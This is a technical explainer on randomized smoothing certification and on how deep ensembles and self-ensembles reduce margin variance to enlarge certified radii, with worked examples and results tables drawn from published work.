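# Deep ensembles and self-ensembles for reducing prediction variance and enlarging certified radii

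## Certified radii, noise and the two kinds of ensemble

A neural network that classifies ordinary inputs accurately can still fail under an adversarial perturbation, a change to the input that is chosen to make the network give a different answer and is often too small for a person to notice. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most frequent answer. It can then prove that no perturbation below a certain size will change that answer. The more often the copies get the same answer, the larger the perturbations it can rule out.

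An ensemble averages the outputs of several predictors, which can make its answers on noisy copies of an input agree more often. The predictors, or members, may be networks trained separately from different random starts (a deep ensemble) or variants of a single trained network (a self-ensemble). A self-ensemble needs only one training run, so it matters whether it makes the answers as consistent as a deep ensemble does.

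The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit, and the network picks the class with the largest logit. The margin is the logit of the most frequent class minus the logit of a rival. If the logit is 5.0 for "cat" and 3.5 for "dog", the margin of cat over dog is 1.5, and an attacker who wants the answer "dog" has to push that margin below zero.

Many defences are supported only by tests in which their designers run known attacks and report how often the network still classifies correctly. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, put a random noise layer before each convolution layer of one network, ran it several times on each image and added up the output probabilities. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the attack they used cut an undefended network's accuracy from 92% to under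 10%, while their network kept 86%. This is a good result against that attack, but it doesn't limit what a better attack could do. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that stronger attacks later broke many defences supported only by such tests.

A certificate at radius r proves that every perturbed version of an input within distance r gets the same prediction, whatever attack produced it. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) point out in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* that an input that fails certification may still be safe.

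### How randomized smoothing certifies an input

Most later work uses the procedure of Cohen and colleagues, which starts from a base classifier and a noise level σ. The base classifier can be a single network or an average of several networks.

1. Make a small batch of noisy copies (they used 100) by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value. Note the class that the base classifier gives most often, and call it A.
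2. Make a much larger fresh batch (they used 100,000) and count how often the base classifier answers A. The second batch has to be fresh, because choosing the winner and measuring its lead on the same draws would flatter the winner.
3. Turn the count into a lower confidence bound on p_A, the true probability that the base classifier answers A under this noise. The bound may exceed the true value with probability at most α, which they set to 0.001.
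4. If the bound is above 1/2, return A and the certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), with the bound in place of p_A. Otherwise abstain.

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a bell curve lies. Distance means the ℓ₂ norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the input values. For images, Cohen and colleagues calculate that a perturbation of length 1.0 could change one pixel value by its full range of 255, or 1,000 pixel values by 8 each.

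If σ = 0.25 and p_A is known to be exactly 0.84, the radius is about 0.25, or one σ. This is because about 84% of a bell curve lies below the point one standard deviation above its mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 0.99. With the same σ, the radius is zero at p_A = 0.5 and 0.58 at p_A = 0.99.

The formula comes from the worst case among all base classifiers that answer A with probability p_A around an input x. Cohen and colleagues use an argument from statistical hypothesis testing to show that, when an attacker shifts x by δ, the probability of A falls most for a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. For that classifier it falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹ and ‖δ‖ is the length of the shift. This stays above 1/2 exactly as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Since no other base classifier can do worse, the radius holds for all of them. The proof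 does not depend on the network's architecture, and the theorem allows the base classifier to be "any deterministic or random function".

This is the largest radius one can certify from p_A alone. The smoothed classifier may still be robust beyond it. Cohen and colleagues construct a smoothed classifier that gives the same answer everywhere but has a certified radius arbitrarily close to zero. A certified radius is therefore a lower bound on robustness, and a larger one can reflect either a more robust classifier or a tighter bound.

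The formula above is the two-class form. It treats all the other classes as a single rival with probability 1 − p_A. If p_B is the probability of the runner-up class, the runner-up form is

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.84 and p_B = 0.10, the runner-up form gives a radius of 0.28, compared with 0.25 for the two-class form. It can also certify when no class reaches one half. For example, p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.20 give a radius of 0.09, while the two-class form has to abstain. However, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* that the runner-up form needs confidence bounds on several class probabilities that all hold at once. The simple way to get them is to divide α by the number of classes. On ImageNet, an image collection with 1,000 classes, this reduces α from 0.001 to one in a million and loosens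 every bound. Delattre and colleagues recover some of the lost tightness by pooling the unlikely classes into groups.

### The number of draws caps the radius

The certified radius is finite even when the base classifier returns A on all n draws. The lower bound on p_A is then α^(1/n), so the largest radius the procedure can report is σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). At α = 0.001, this gives the following values.

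| Draws (n) | Best possible lower bound on p_A | Largest radius | With σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 0.95 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of draws raises the ceiling on the certified radius by less than the one before. With 1,000 draws the ceiling is about 2.5σ, so an ensemble that raised p_A from 0.995 to 0.9999 would barely increase the certified radius. With 100,000 draws, certifying one image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, using a 2018 graphics card. Zargarbashi and colleagues consider even about 2,000 network evaluations per input too much computation for many uses.

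### Certified accuracy and average certified radius

Each certified radius applies to one input, so comparing methods requires a summary over a test set. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the procedure classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r, counting abstentions as failures. It is close to ordinary accuracy under noise at r = 0 and never increases as r grows.

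Often one method is better at the small radii on that curve and another at the large ones. For this reason *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) also reported the average certified radius (ACR), which is the mean certified radius over the test set, with the radius set to zero wherever the prediction is wrong. Wrong predictions are set to zero because they can be stable too, and a certificate guarantees only stability. For example, if a test set has two correct predictions with radii 0.6 and 0.3, one wrong prediction with radius 0.5, and one abstention, the ACR is 0.9/4, or about 0.23. Without the zero rule, it would be 0.35.

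The figures below, from Zhai and colleagues, are for CIFAR-10 networks trained on images with added Gaussian noise, as Cohen and colleagues recommend.

| σ | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.50 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.00 | r = 1.50 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 60% | 43% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0.416 |
| 0.50 | 65% | 54% | 41% | 32% | 23% | 9% | 0.491 |
| 1.00 | 47% | 39% | 34% | 28% | 21% | 14% | 0.458 |

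More noise lowers accuracy near r = 0 but allows certificates at larger radii. The first row is zero at r = 1.00 because 100,000 draws at σ = 0.25 cap the certified radius at 0.95. ACR is also the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, and joining the points of the first row with straight lines gives an area of 0.416. Because the cap cuts off that curve, ACR depends on the number of draws as well as on the classifier. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that the field should stop using ACR, mainly because it rewards gains on easy inputs far more than gains on hard ones. Most of the ensemble results are nonetheless reported as ACR.

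### Three things that vary

Papers on ensembles and smoothing tend to use "variance" without specifying what varies. The term can refer to three different things, which are reduced by different methods.

Suppose one trained network classifies many noisy copies of the same image in a two-class problem, and its margin is normally distributed across the copies with mean 2.0 and standard deviation 2.0. The variance of the margin across copies is the noise variance. The margin is positive on 84% of copies, so p_A = 0.84. Each copy casts one vote, decided only by the sign of its margin, so a margin of 0.1 counts as much as a margin of 10.

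Retraining the network with only the random seed changed may give an average margin of 1.6 on the same image, which with the same spread gives p_A = 0.79. This variation between training runs is the training variance. It affects which p_A a run produces, but doesn't make the finished network's votes any less steady.

An estimate of the first network's p_A from 1,000 draws will typically miss the true value of 0.84 by a percentage point or so. The certificate allows for this sampling error by using a lower bound on p_A. If exactly 840 of the 1,000 draws return A, the lower bound is about 0.80, and the radius at σ = 0.25 falls from its true value of 0.249 to 0.21. With 84,000 of 100,000 draws, the radius is 0.245. More draws cannot raise it above 0.249, whereas a base classifier with p_A = 0.90 has a true radius of 0.32.

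Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, split each logit into a clean part, which varies between training runs, and a part that the noise contributes. They note that extra noise draws only bring the estimate of p_A closer to its true value. They then add the variances of the two parts into one margin variance, which averaging over members can reduce. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*, refer to both the variance of the margin and the variance of p_A. For a fixed network and input, p_A is a single number, so strictly its variance can only come from retraining or sampling error. They seem to have in mind a reduction in the variance of the margin.

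### Deep ensembles and self-ensembles

The deep ensemble took its present form in Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They wanted networks that signal when they are unsure, and certificates played no part. Their recipe trains several networks (five by default) on the full training set, each from its own random starting weights and with the examples in its own random order. The older practice of giving each member a different resample of the data made results worse, and they point out that such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. They averaged the members' output probabilities. Horváth and colleagues, who used the resulting group as a base classifier for smoothing, averaged the logits:

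f̄(x) = (1/k) Σ f_l(x), for members l = 1 to k.

A self-ensemble averages predictions from one trained network in the same way. The predictions may come from differently masked copies of the input, several output heads, sub-networks inside the larger network, or repeated denoisings of the same input. Dong and colleagues use masks that set some points of a time series to zero, with the same m masks for every input. The network processes each noisy copy of the input once per mask. The average of those m outputs decides one vote, so n noisy copies give n votes.

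Certification counts votes, and each vote is itself an average over the members, so there are two levels. The 2017 method with noise layers had only one, since the random noise itself created the members. The name "self-ensemble" is older than its use with certificates. Because each vote averages over all the members, five masks and 100,000 draws take 500,000 network evaluations per input, the same as five separate networks of that size, but the masks need only one training run instead of five.

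The theorem of Cohen and colleagues explicitly allows random base functions, and the proof in its appendix works with the probability that such a function gives a certain output at each point. The certificate would therefore remain valid if the masks were drawn afresh and independently for every vote, with p_A covering the randomness of the masks as well as that of the noise. Dong and colleagues nevertheless hold that the masks have to stay fixed. They rejected Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of a network at prediction time, arguing that a model with random outputs gets no guarantee. They rely on an earlier theorem by Li and colleagues, which they say requires identical outputs for identical inputs. Cohen and colleagues showed that this earlier bound gives a smaller radius for the same class probabilities, so radii from the time-series work and the image work are not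 quite comparable.

### Masks that make members and masks that are the noise

The time-series method smooths with Gaussian noise and uses masks only to create ensemble members. Other certified classifiers use random masks in place of the Gaussian noise, so their results are not direct evidence about self-ensembles. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, hide randomly chosen pixels, classify the partly hidden images and take a vote. Their certificates cover a median of 8 changed pixels on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 16 on ImageNet.

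This works because most of the masked copies hide the attacker's change. If each copy of a 100-word text keeps 10 words at random and an attacker has changed one word, 90% of the copies hide that word and get the same votes as before. At most 10% of the votes can change, so a class with more than 60% of them keeps its majority. With three changed words, about 27% of the votes can change, so the class needs a little over 77%.

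RanMASK, a text classifier that *CERT-ED* (2024) uses as its baseline, certifies the number of replaced words in this way. *MaskPure* (2024) reports that, on a set of news articles, RanMASK's median certificate rose from one changed word to five as the share of hidden words rose from 40% to 90%, while accuracy fell from 96.2% to 91.1%. *RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to search ranking by voting over masked copies of each document.

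A mask used as noise needs a low keep ratio, the share of input values it leaves unchanged, because otherwise the attacker's changes would remain in too many of the masked copies. RanMASK got its five-word certificate at a keep ratio of 0.1. A mask used to create an ensemble member needs a higher keep ratio so that the network has enough input to classify well. The variance analysis by Dong and colleagues assumes a keep ratio close to 1.

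## How averaging changes the variance of the margin and the radius

The average of several ensemble members has the same mean margin as a typical member, but its margin varies less, as long as the members do not all vary together. Horváth and colleagues worked out the size of this reduction and its effect on the certified radius.

### The variance of an average

Horváth and colleagues model a member's logits on one fixed input as the sum of two random parts, y = y_c + y_p. The training part y_c is the network's output on the clean input. It varies between training runs, with mean c and covariance matrix Σ_c, which lists the variance of each logit and how each pair of logits varies together. The noise part y_p is the change that Gaussian noise on the input makes to those logits. It has mean zero and covariance matrix Σ_p. They assume that the two parts are independent, arguing that training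 has large-scale effects on the network, while the effect of the noise depends only on the network's behaviour close to the input.

Let class 1 be the most frequent class and class i a rival. The margin y_1 − y_i then has mean c_1 − c_i, and each part adds to its variance an amount of the form

v = σ_1² + σ_i² − 2ρσ_1σ_i,

where σ_1 and σ_i are the standard deviations of the two logits in that part and ρ is the correlation between them. If the noise pushes both logits up together, ρ is high and the margin hardly moves. The training part gives the training variance v_c, the noise part gives the noise variance v_p, and the total is v_c + v_p.

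For an ensemble, the model gives all k members the same mean and the same two covariance matrices. It sets the covariance between two different members to scaled-down copies of these matrices, ζ_cΣ_c for the training parts and ζ_pΣ_p for the noise parts. These assumptions are plausible for networks that share an architecture and training method and differ only in random seed.

The rest is the ordinary rule for the variance of a sum. The sum of k margins has k variance terms of size v and k(k − 1) covariance terms of size ζv. Averaging divides the sum by k and therefore its variance by k², so

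variance of the average / variance of one member = (k + k(k − 1)ζ) / k² = (1 + ζ(k − 1)) / k.

The formula applies to the training variance with ζ_c and to the noise variance with ζ_p. As k grows, the ratio falls towards ζ, because averaging cannot remove the variation the members share. With ζ = 0.5, five members reduce the variance to 60% of its original value and ten reduce it to 55%. Averaging removes a fraction (1 − ζ)(1 − 1/k) of the variance, so five members achieve 80% of the reduction possible with unlimited members, and ten achieve 90%, whatever the value of ζ.

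In *CEAR*, Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026) train each ensemble member at a different noise level to increase diversity, so the covariances between members are unlikely to be equal. In *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing*, Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2023) extend the analysis to members from different training methods. They show that the variance of an equally weighted average is at most β + (α − β)/k, where α is the largest variance of any member and β is the largest covariance between any two. They warn that averaging may do harm when β exceeds α, since the bound then rises with k.

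With these definitions β cannot exceed α, because the covariance of two quantities is at most the larger of their variances. But the covariance can exceed the smaller variance, and then the average varies more than the steadier member does alone. For example, if two members have the same mean margin, variances of 1 and 4, and a correlation of 0.8, their covariance is 1.6 and their average has a variance of (1 + 4 + 3.2)/4 = 2.05, about twice that of the steadier member.

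### From a smaller variance to a larger radius

Suppose there are two classes and the margin is normally distributed over noise draws, with mean μ and standard deviation s. The base classifier answers A whenever the margin is positive, so p_A = Φ(μ/s). Putting this into the radius formula R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) makes Φ and Φ⁻¹ cancel:

R = σμ/s.

Here σ is the noise level on the input and s is the resulting standard deviation of the margin. Averaging leaves μ unchanged and multiplies s by the square root of the variance ratio, so the radius grows by a factor of one over that square root.

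The table below applies this to a margin with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, at σ = 0.25, with five members. The values of ζ are illustrative, and the radii assume that p_A is known exactly.

| | Variance ratio | Standard deviation | p_A | Radius | Radius with unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 1 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.25 | – |
| Five members, ζ = 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
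| Five members, ζ = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Five members, ζ = 0 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.56 | no limit |

At ζ = 0.9, five members take five times the computation and increase the radius by about 4%, and further members add almost nothing. At ζ = 0.5, five members increase it by 29%. Once an ensemble has a handful of members, the correlation between them therefore affects the radius more than their number does.

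With more than two classes, A wins a vote only if its margin over every other class is positive. Horváth and colleagues compute the probability that A wins numerically from a multivariate normal distribution. They then work out which radii the certification procedure would report. The number of votes for A among n draws follows a binomial distribution, and each possible count gives one lower bound on p_A and therefore one radius.

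A second route from variance to p_A does not need the margin to be normal. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often any random quantity can fall far from its mean, whatever its distribution. The margin over rival i has to fall by its whole mean μ_i before it reaches zero, so the probability of this is at most v_i/μ_i², where v_i is its variance. Adding up these probabilities over all the rivals gives

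p_A ≥ 1 − Σ v_i/μ_i².

Liu and colleagues use this bound to explain why a larger ensemble has a larger radius, but it is too loose to predict an actual radius. For the single member in the table it gives p_A ≥ 0. For five members with ζ = 0.5 it gives p_A ≥ 0.4, which is too low to certify any radius, whereas the normal distribution gives 0.90. The bound does show that lowering the variance raises a guaranteed minimum for p_A under any distribution, provided the mean margins are positive and stay the same.

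### When the mean margin is negative

Requiring a positive mean excludes some cases if the margin is that of the correct class. Suppose the correct class has a mean margin of −0.5 over its only rival, again with a standard deviation of 1. It wins 31% of the votes, so the smoothed prediction is wrong. Averaging five members with ζ = 0.5 reduces the standard deviation to 0.77, which lowers the correct class's share of the votes to 26%.

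The wrong class meanwhile rises from 69% to 74%, and its certified radius grows from 0.125 to 0.16. The reduction in variance is the same as before, but here it stabilizes a wrong prediction. The standard average certified radius counts this radius as zero both before and after averaging, so it doesn't reflect the increase. The increase still matters to anyone who takes a large certified radius as a sign that the prediction is correct.

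Averaging can still correct an error when the members disagree about the input. If one network has a mean margin of −0.5 for the correct class and two others have 1.0 each, the average is 0.5 and the prediction becomes correct. Reducing the noise variance alone cannot correct this error because it doesn't change the mean margin. The members must differ in their typical predictions for the input, not just in how they react to noise.

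### What is still random after training

In the model, both parts of the logits are random, but certification starts after training. By then the training part of every member is fixed and only sets the mean margin, so ζ_p alone determines how much averaging reduces variation in the votes.

For independently trained networks, ζ_c should be zero because their random seeds are independent. The noise parts are still correlated, because every member receives the same noisy copy and was trained on the same data. Versions of a single network also share the training run. If that run produced a low margin on some input, all the versions start from it, and ζ_c is close to 1.

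To quantify the difference, we split the variance of 1 in the earlier example into 0.5 from training and 0.5 from noise. We assume that ζ_p is 0.8 in both kinds of ensemble and that the versions of one network share its training part completely. These values are again illustrative. An "unlucky" or "lucky" trained network, or trained group, has a mean margin one standard deviation below or above the average for such training.

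| Result of training | One network | Five versions of that network | Five independent networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlucky | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Lucky | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.51 |

In this two-class example, both ensembles increase the average radius by 9% because they have the same ζ_p. The deep ensemble of five independent networks also narrows the range of radii. An unlucky deep ensemble still has a radius of 0.26, whereas a self-ensemble of five versions of an unlucky network has a radius of 0.11. The self-ensemble has the larger radius when its single training run is lucky, but it isn't possible to choose a lucky run separately for each input.

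Averaging reduces the variation between training runs, which makes a correct prediction less likely on inputs that most runs get wrong. If the correct class has a mean margin of −0.5 over all training runs, with a standard deviation of 1 between runs, 31% of single networks will still classify the input correctly after smoothing, compared with 13% of ensembles of five independent networks.

Some of this luck is visible even in averages over many test images, where good and bad luck on single images largely cancel. Horváth and colleagues trained 50 small image networks with different seeds and evaluated them singly and as ten ensembles of five. The standard deviation of the average certified radius was 0.0046 across single networks and 0.0025 across ensembles. Averaging five independent quantities would reduce 0.0046 to 0.0021. The measured 0.0025 is close to that, but it is a rough estimate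 because it comes from only ten ensembles.

With more than two classes, averaging independently trained networks can also increase the typical radius, because the networks differ in which rival class comes closest. Suppose one network's margin for "cat" is 0.5 over "dog" and 1.5 over "deer", and another's is 1.5 over "dog" and 0.5 over "deer". Each network's smallest margin is 0.5, but their average has a margin of 1.0 over both rivals. Versions of one network are more likely to have the same closest rival, in which case averaging them doesn't increase the typical smallest margin.

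### The correlation as an angle between gradients

For small noise ε, a network's margin is approximately a linear function of the noise: z(x + ε) ≈ z(x) + g·ε. The vector g is the gradient of the margin, which points in the direction in the input space that raises the margin fastest and whose length ‖g‖ gives the steepness. Gaussian noise of level σ then gives the margin a standard deviation of σ‖g‖. Two members with gradients g_1 and g_2 have a covariance of σ²g_1·g_2, so the correlation between their noise parts is

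g_1·g_2 / (‖g_1‖‖g_2‖),

which is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, also called their cosine similarity. If all the gradients have the same length, ζ_p in the variance formula is the mean cosine similarity over all pairs of members. If the lengths differ, the steepest members count for more in the average.

The gradient of the averaged margin is the average of the members' gradients. If those gradients are equally long and point the same way, averaging changes neither the gradient's length nor the noise variance. If they are at right angles to each other, averaging k of them shortens the gradient by a factor of √k.

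Substituting s = σ‖g‖ into R = σμ/s gives R = z(x)/‖g‖. This radius does not depend on σ and equals the distance from the input to the point where the linear margin reaches zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that it is exact for a two-class linear classifier, which answers according to the sign of w·x + b. For such a classifier, p_A = Φ(|w·x + b|/(σ‖w‖)), and the certified radius is |w·x + b|/‖w‖, the true distance to the decision boundary. The certificate is tight because a perturbation just beyond that radius can change the answer.

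In the linear approximation, an ensemble increases the radius by shrinking the margin's gradient while keeping the margin the same. The single member in the first example has a margin of 1 and a gradient of length 4, so the boundary is at a distance of 0.25. Five members with a mean cosine similarity of 0.5 have an average gradient of length 3.1, which increases the distance to 0.32. Some training methods push the members' gradients apart to make the average gradient shorter still.

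Giving each member its own noisy copy of the input would lower ζ_p by making the noise parts independent, and the standard deviation of the averaged margin would fall by a factor of √k. But an attacker's shift of length ‖δ‖ appears in all k copies, so it moves the long input formed by joining them by √k‖δ‖. The radius for the original input is therefore the radius for the long input divided by √k. For linear margins with gradients of equal length, this exactly cancels the gain and leaves the radius of a single member. Members that share a noisy copy have a larger radius than that whenever their gradients differ in direction.

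### Testing the model on 50 networks

The explanation of why ensembles get larger certificates depends on these assumptions, but the certificate does not, because it is computed only from vote counts. Horváth and colleagues tested the explanation on the 50 small networks, which were ResNet20s (a standard design with about 270,000 parameters) trained for CIFAR-10. Using 100 clean images and 1,000 noise draws per image, they compared the measured distributions and covariance matrices with those of the model.

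At σ = 0.25, the agreement was very close. The logits on clean images followed the assumed normal distribution across networks, and the training and noise parts were almost uncorrelated. Over all 1,225 pairs of networks, the covariance between two members looked like a scaled-down copy of the covariance within one, as the model requires. Horváth and colleagues judge the fit by eye from plots and report that the differences in the covariance matrices are hard to see.

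The linear assumption fits less well when the noise is strong. If the margin were linear, noise in opposite directions would cancel, and its mean effect on each logit would be zero. The measured mean effects were very close to zero at σ = 0.25 but much more widely spread at σ = 1.0 (the figure's caption gives this noise level as 0.5, while the text gives 1.0). With strong noise, the mean margin can therefore differ noticeably from the margin on the clean image, and the gradient at the clean image no longer describes the noise's effect.

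Most of the model still holds if the training part is redefined as the network's mean output over noisy copies of the image. The noise part then has mean zero by construction, and the fit is good again at the higher noise level. The formula R = σμ/s also remains usable in the two-class case, with μ as the mean margin under noise. However, strong noise undermines the interpretation of ζ_p as an angle between gradients at the clean image.

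Even a close fit like this is weaker evidence for large radii than for small ones. A radius of 3σ requires p_A to be about 0.999, so it depends on the one noisy copy in a thousand with the lowest margin. A distribution can match a normal curve near its centre but differ from it that far out, and 1,000 draws per image include very few from that region. The test also covered only independently trained networks, so the covariance between masked or multi-headed versions of one network may not have the same simple form.

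### One input in detail

Horváth and colleagues also measured the model's parameters for one randomly chosen image at σ = 0.25. They found ζ_c ≈ 0, as expected for independent seeds, and ζ_p ≈ 0.82, with a standard error of about 0.05. In the linear reading, this ζ_p corresponds to an angle of about 35° between the gradients of two networks. Two random directions in CIFAR-10's 3,072-dimensional input space would be almost at right angles, so an angle of 35° means that separately trained networks react to noise in much the same way.

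With 1,000 draws, the model predicts that going from one network to 50 increases the expected certified radius by 191%, while using 50 times as many draws with a single network increases it by only 28%. ETH SRI, the ETH Zurich laboratory behind the work, explains in a summary for general readers that a larger ensemble moves the whole distribution of reported radii upwards, while more draws mostly narrow it. More draws help more than a larger ensemble on inputs where a single network already has p_A close to 1, because the number of draws then limits the radius and an ensemble can improve little.

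The predicted 191% is hard to reconcile with a ζ_p of 0.82. At that correlation, averaging cannot reduce the noise variance below 82% of its original value, so the radius in the two-class formula can grow by at most about 10%, since 1/√0.82 is about 1.10. The prediction is so much higher mainly because it computes p_A from the total variance, which includes the training variance, as though every vote came from a newly trained network or ensemble. Averaging 50 independent networks reduces that training variance to 2% of its original value.

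In an actual certification, the same trained networks cast all the votes, so the 191% may differ from the gain from certifying the ensemble instead of one of the 50 networks on that image. In the example where training and noise each contribute half the variance, averaging five independent networks reduces the total variance from 1 to 0.52. The method of Horváth and colleagues then gives a rise in the radius from 0.25 to 0.35, or 39%, but the radius of an average trained network rises only from 0.35 to 0.39, or 9%.

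Real images have more than two classes, so the gain can exceed 10% without any change in ζ_p, for instance when the runner-up class differs between networks. But the gains that Horváth and colleagues measured were much closer to 10% than to 191%. On 500 test images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, their ensembles of 3 to 10 networks increased the average certified radius by between 5% and 21% over the strongest single model.

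## Independently trained networks: method and measured gains

The most detailed measurements of deep ensembles under randomized smoothing come from Horváth and colleagues (ICLR 2022). Their procedure changes only the base classifier.

1. Train k networks with the same architecture, training method and noise level, changing only the random seed.
2. Add one draw of Gaussian noise to the input and run all k networks on that same noisy copy. Average their logits and take the class with the largest average. This is one vote.
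3. Repeat this for every draw, and certify from the vote counts exactly as for a single network.

Suppose three networks have margins of 1.0, −1.0 and 1.8 for "cat" over "dog" on one noisy copy. The average margin is 0.6, so the ensemble predicts "cat", although the second network alone would predict "dog".

The CIFAR-10 experiments used ten ResNet110s (1.7 million parameters each) and fifty of the smaller ResNet20s for most training methods and noise levels. The ImageNet experiments used three ResNet50s (26 million parameters each). Certification used 100,000 noise samples per image on 500 test images from each dataset, so each image counts for 0.2 percentage points of certified accuracy.

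For their CIFAR-10 comparisons, they chose the single network that scored best on 500 other images. On ImageNet, they chose it using the test images themselves, which slightly favours the single network.

### Why the certificate still holds

The k networks and the averaging step form one function from inputs to classes. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues holds for any such function, so it applies to the ensemble without a new proof. Liu and colleagues state it explicitly for ensembles. The only difference is that p_A is now the probability that class A has the highest averaged logit.

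The rule for combining the networks must be set before their votes are collected. Sadig and colleagues, for example, give more weight to networks with higher certified accuracy, but they compute the weights once on separate validation images and then keep them fixed.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, call this order "Ensemble-before-Smoothing". The alternative, used in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling*, is to smooth each network separately and combine the results. Each network's class probabilities then have their own sampling error, and a certificate must account for all of these errors at once. Horváth and colleagues point out that the earlier work did not do this, so its results describe robustness over the data as a whole and do not certify individual inputs.

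Combining finished certificates can produce an unsound one, even without sampling error. Mangal et al. (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, showed this for cascades, which run several certified networks in a fixed order and return the first certified answer. Suppose the first network cannot certify its answer on an image, and the second certifies "cat". On a slightly shifted copy, the first network may be able to certify "dog", so the cascade returns "dog". The second network's certificate still holds for that network, but the cascade no longer returns its answer. An ensemble that averages before the vote avoids this problem because its single certificate applies to the combined classifier.

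The theorem does not specify how to combine the networks' outputs, so Horváth and colleagues compared several rules. With ten ResNet110s trained on noisy images at σ = 0.25, the average certified radius (ACR) was 0.541 when they averaged the logits, 0.540 when they averaged the output probabilities, and 0.529 when they counted only each network's top class. A single network had an ACR of 0.450, so counting top classes still achieved 87% of the gain from averaging logits.

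### Three ways to train the members

The size of the gain depends heavily on how the members are trained to handle noise. Horváth and colleagues built ensembles with three training methods.

Gaussian augmentation, the method of Cohen and colleagues, adds fresh noise to each training image and otherwise trains the network as usual. The network learns to classify each noisy copy correctly, but training does not compare its outputs on different copies of the same image.

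Consistency regularization, which Jeong and Shin introduced in 2020, compares the network's outputs on several noisy copies of each training image. The training loss includes a penalty that grows as these outputs move away from their average, so training directly favors outputs that vary little under noise.

Salman and colleagues (2019) introduced SmoothAdv, a method for adversarially training the smoothed classifier. For each training image, it searches within a set distance for a shifted image that the smoothed classifier handles poorly. It averages the network's class probabilities over m noisy copies and takes T gradient steps to lower the average probability of the correct class. The network then trains on noisy copies of the shifted image.

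This search makes training slow. At σ = 0.25, Horváth and colleagues used ten steps with eight noisy copies each, or 80 gradient computations per image in every pass through the data. Training one ResNet110 this way took 103 hours on one graphics card, compared with 3.3 hours for consistency regularization and 1.7 hours for Gaussian augmentation. Training ten such networks on the same card would take about six weeks.

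### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives the ACR of one ResNet110 and of an ensemble of ten, with the relative gain.

| Training method | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.450 → 0.541 (+20%) | 0.535 → 0.648 (+21%) | 0.532 → 0.607 (+14%) |
| Consistency | 0.546 → 0.583 (+7%) | 0.708 → 0.756 (+7%) | 0.778 → 0.809 (+4%) |
| SmoothAdv | 0.527 → 0.560 (+6%) | 0.707 → 0.730 (+3%) | 0.844 → 0.855 (+1%) |

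Ensembles have a higher ACR than single networks in all nine cases, but the gain varies widely. In three cases, it is below the 5% to 21% range that Horváth and colleagues report in their abstract. One of these is the SmoothAdv ensemble at σ = 1.00. Its ACR of 0.86 is the best CIFAR-10 result in the abstract, but the single network already had 0.844.

A better training method also raised the ACR more than averaging did. At σ = 0.50, an ensemble of ten Gaussian-trained networks reached 0.648, while a single network trained with consistency regularization reached 0.708 in about a fifth of the ensemble's training time.

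| Base classifier, σ = 0.50 | r = 0 | r = 0.50 | r = 1.00 | r = 1.50 | r = 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, one | 65.8% | 42.2% | 22.0% | 10.8% | 6.6% |
| Gaussian, ten | 69.0% | 49.8% | 29.8% | 15.0% | 9.6% |
| Consistency, one | 63.2% | 48.8% | 36.0% | 22.4% | 16.4% |
| Consistency, ten | 65.0% | 49.4% | 38.6% | 26.2% | 19.8% |
| SmoothAdv, one | 52.6% | 46.0% | 37.2% | 28.0% | 23.4% |
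| SmoothAdv, ten | 52.4% | 45.8% | 38.8% | 30.4% | 25.0% |

The Gaussian-trained ensemble is the most accurate at small radii, and the SmoothAdv ensemble at large ones. Horváth and colleagues report relative gains of up to 45% in certified accuracy. The 45% gain is a rise from 6.6% to 9.6% at r = 1.75, or 15 more images out of 500.

### Why steadier members leave less to gain

Averaging adds less when the networks are trained with consistency regularization or SmoothAdv, which already make a single network's votes steady. This steadiness alone can't explain the smaller gain, because under the two-class formula R = σμ/s, steady and unsteady members would gain the same percentage if their correlations were equal.

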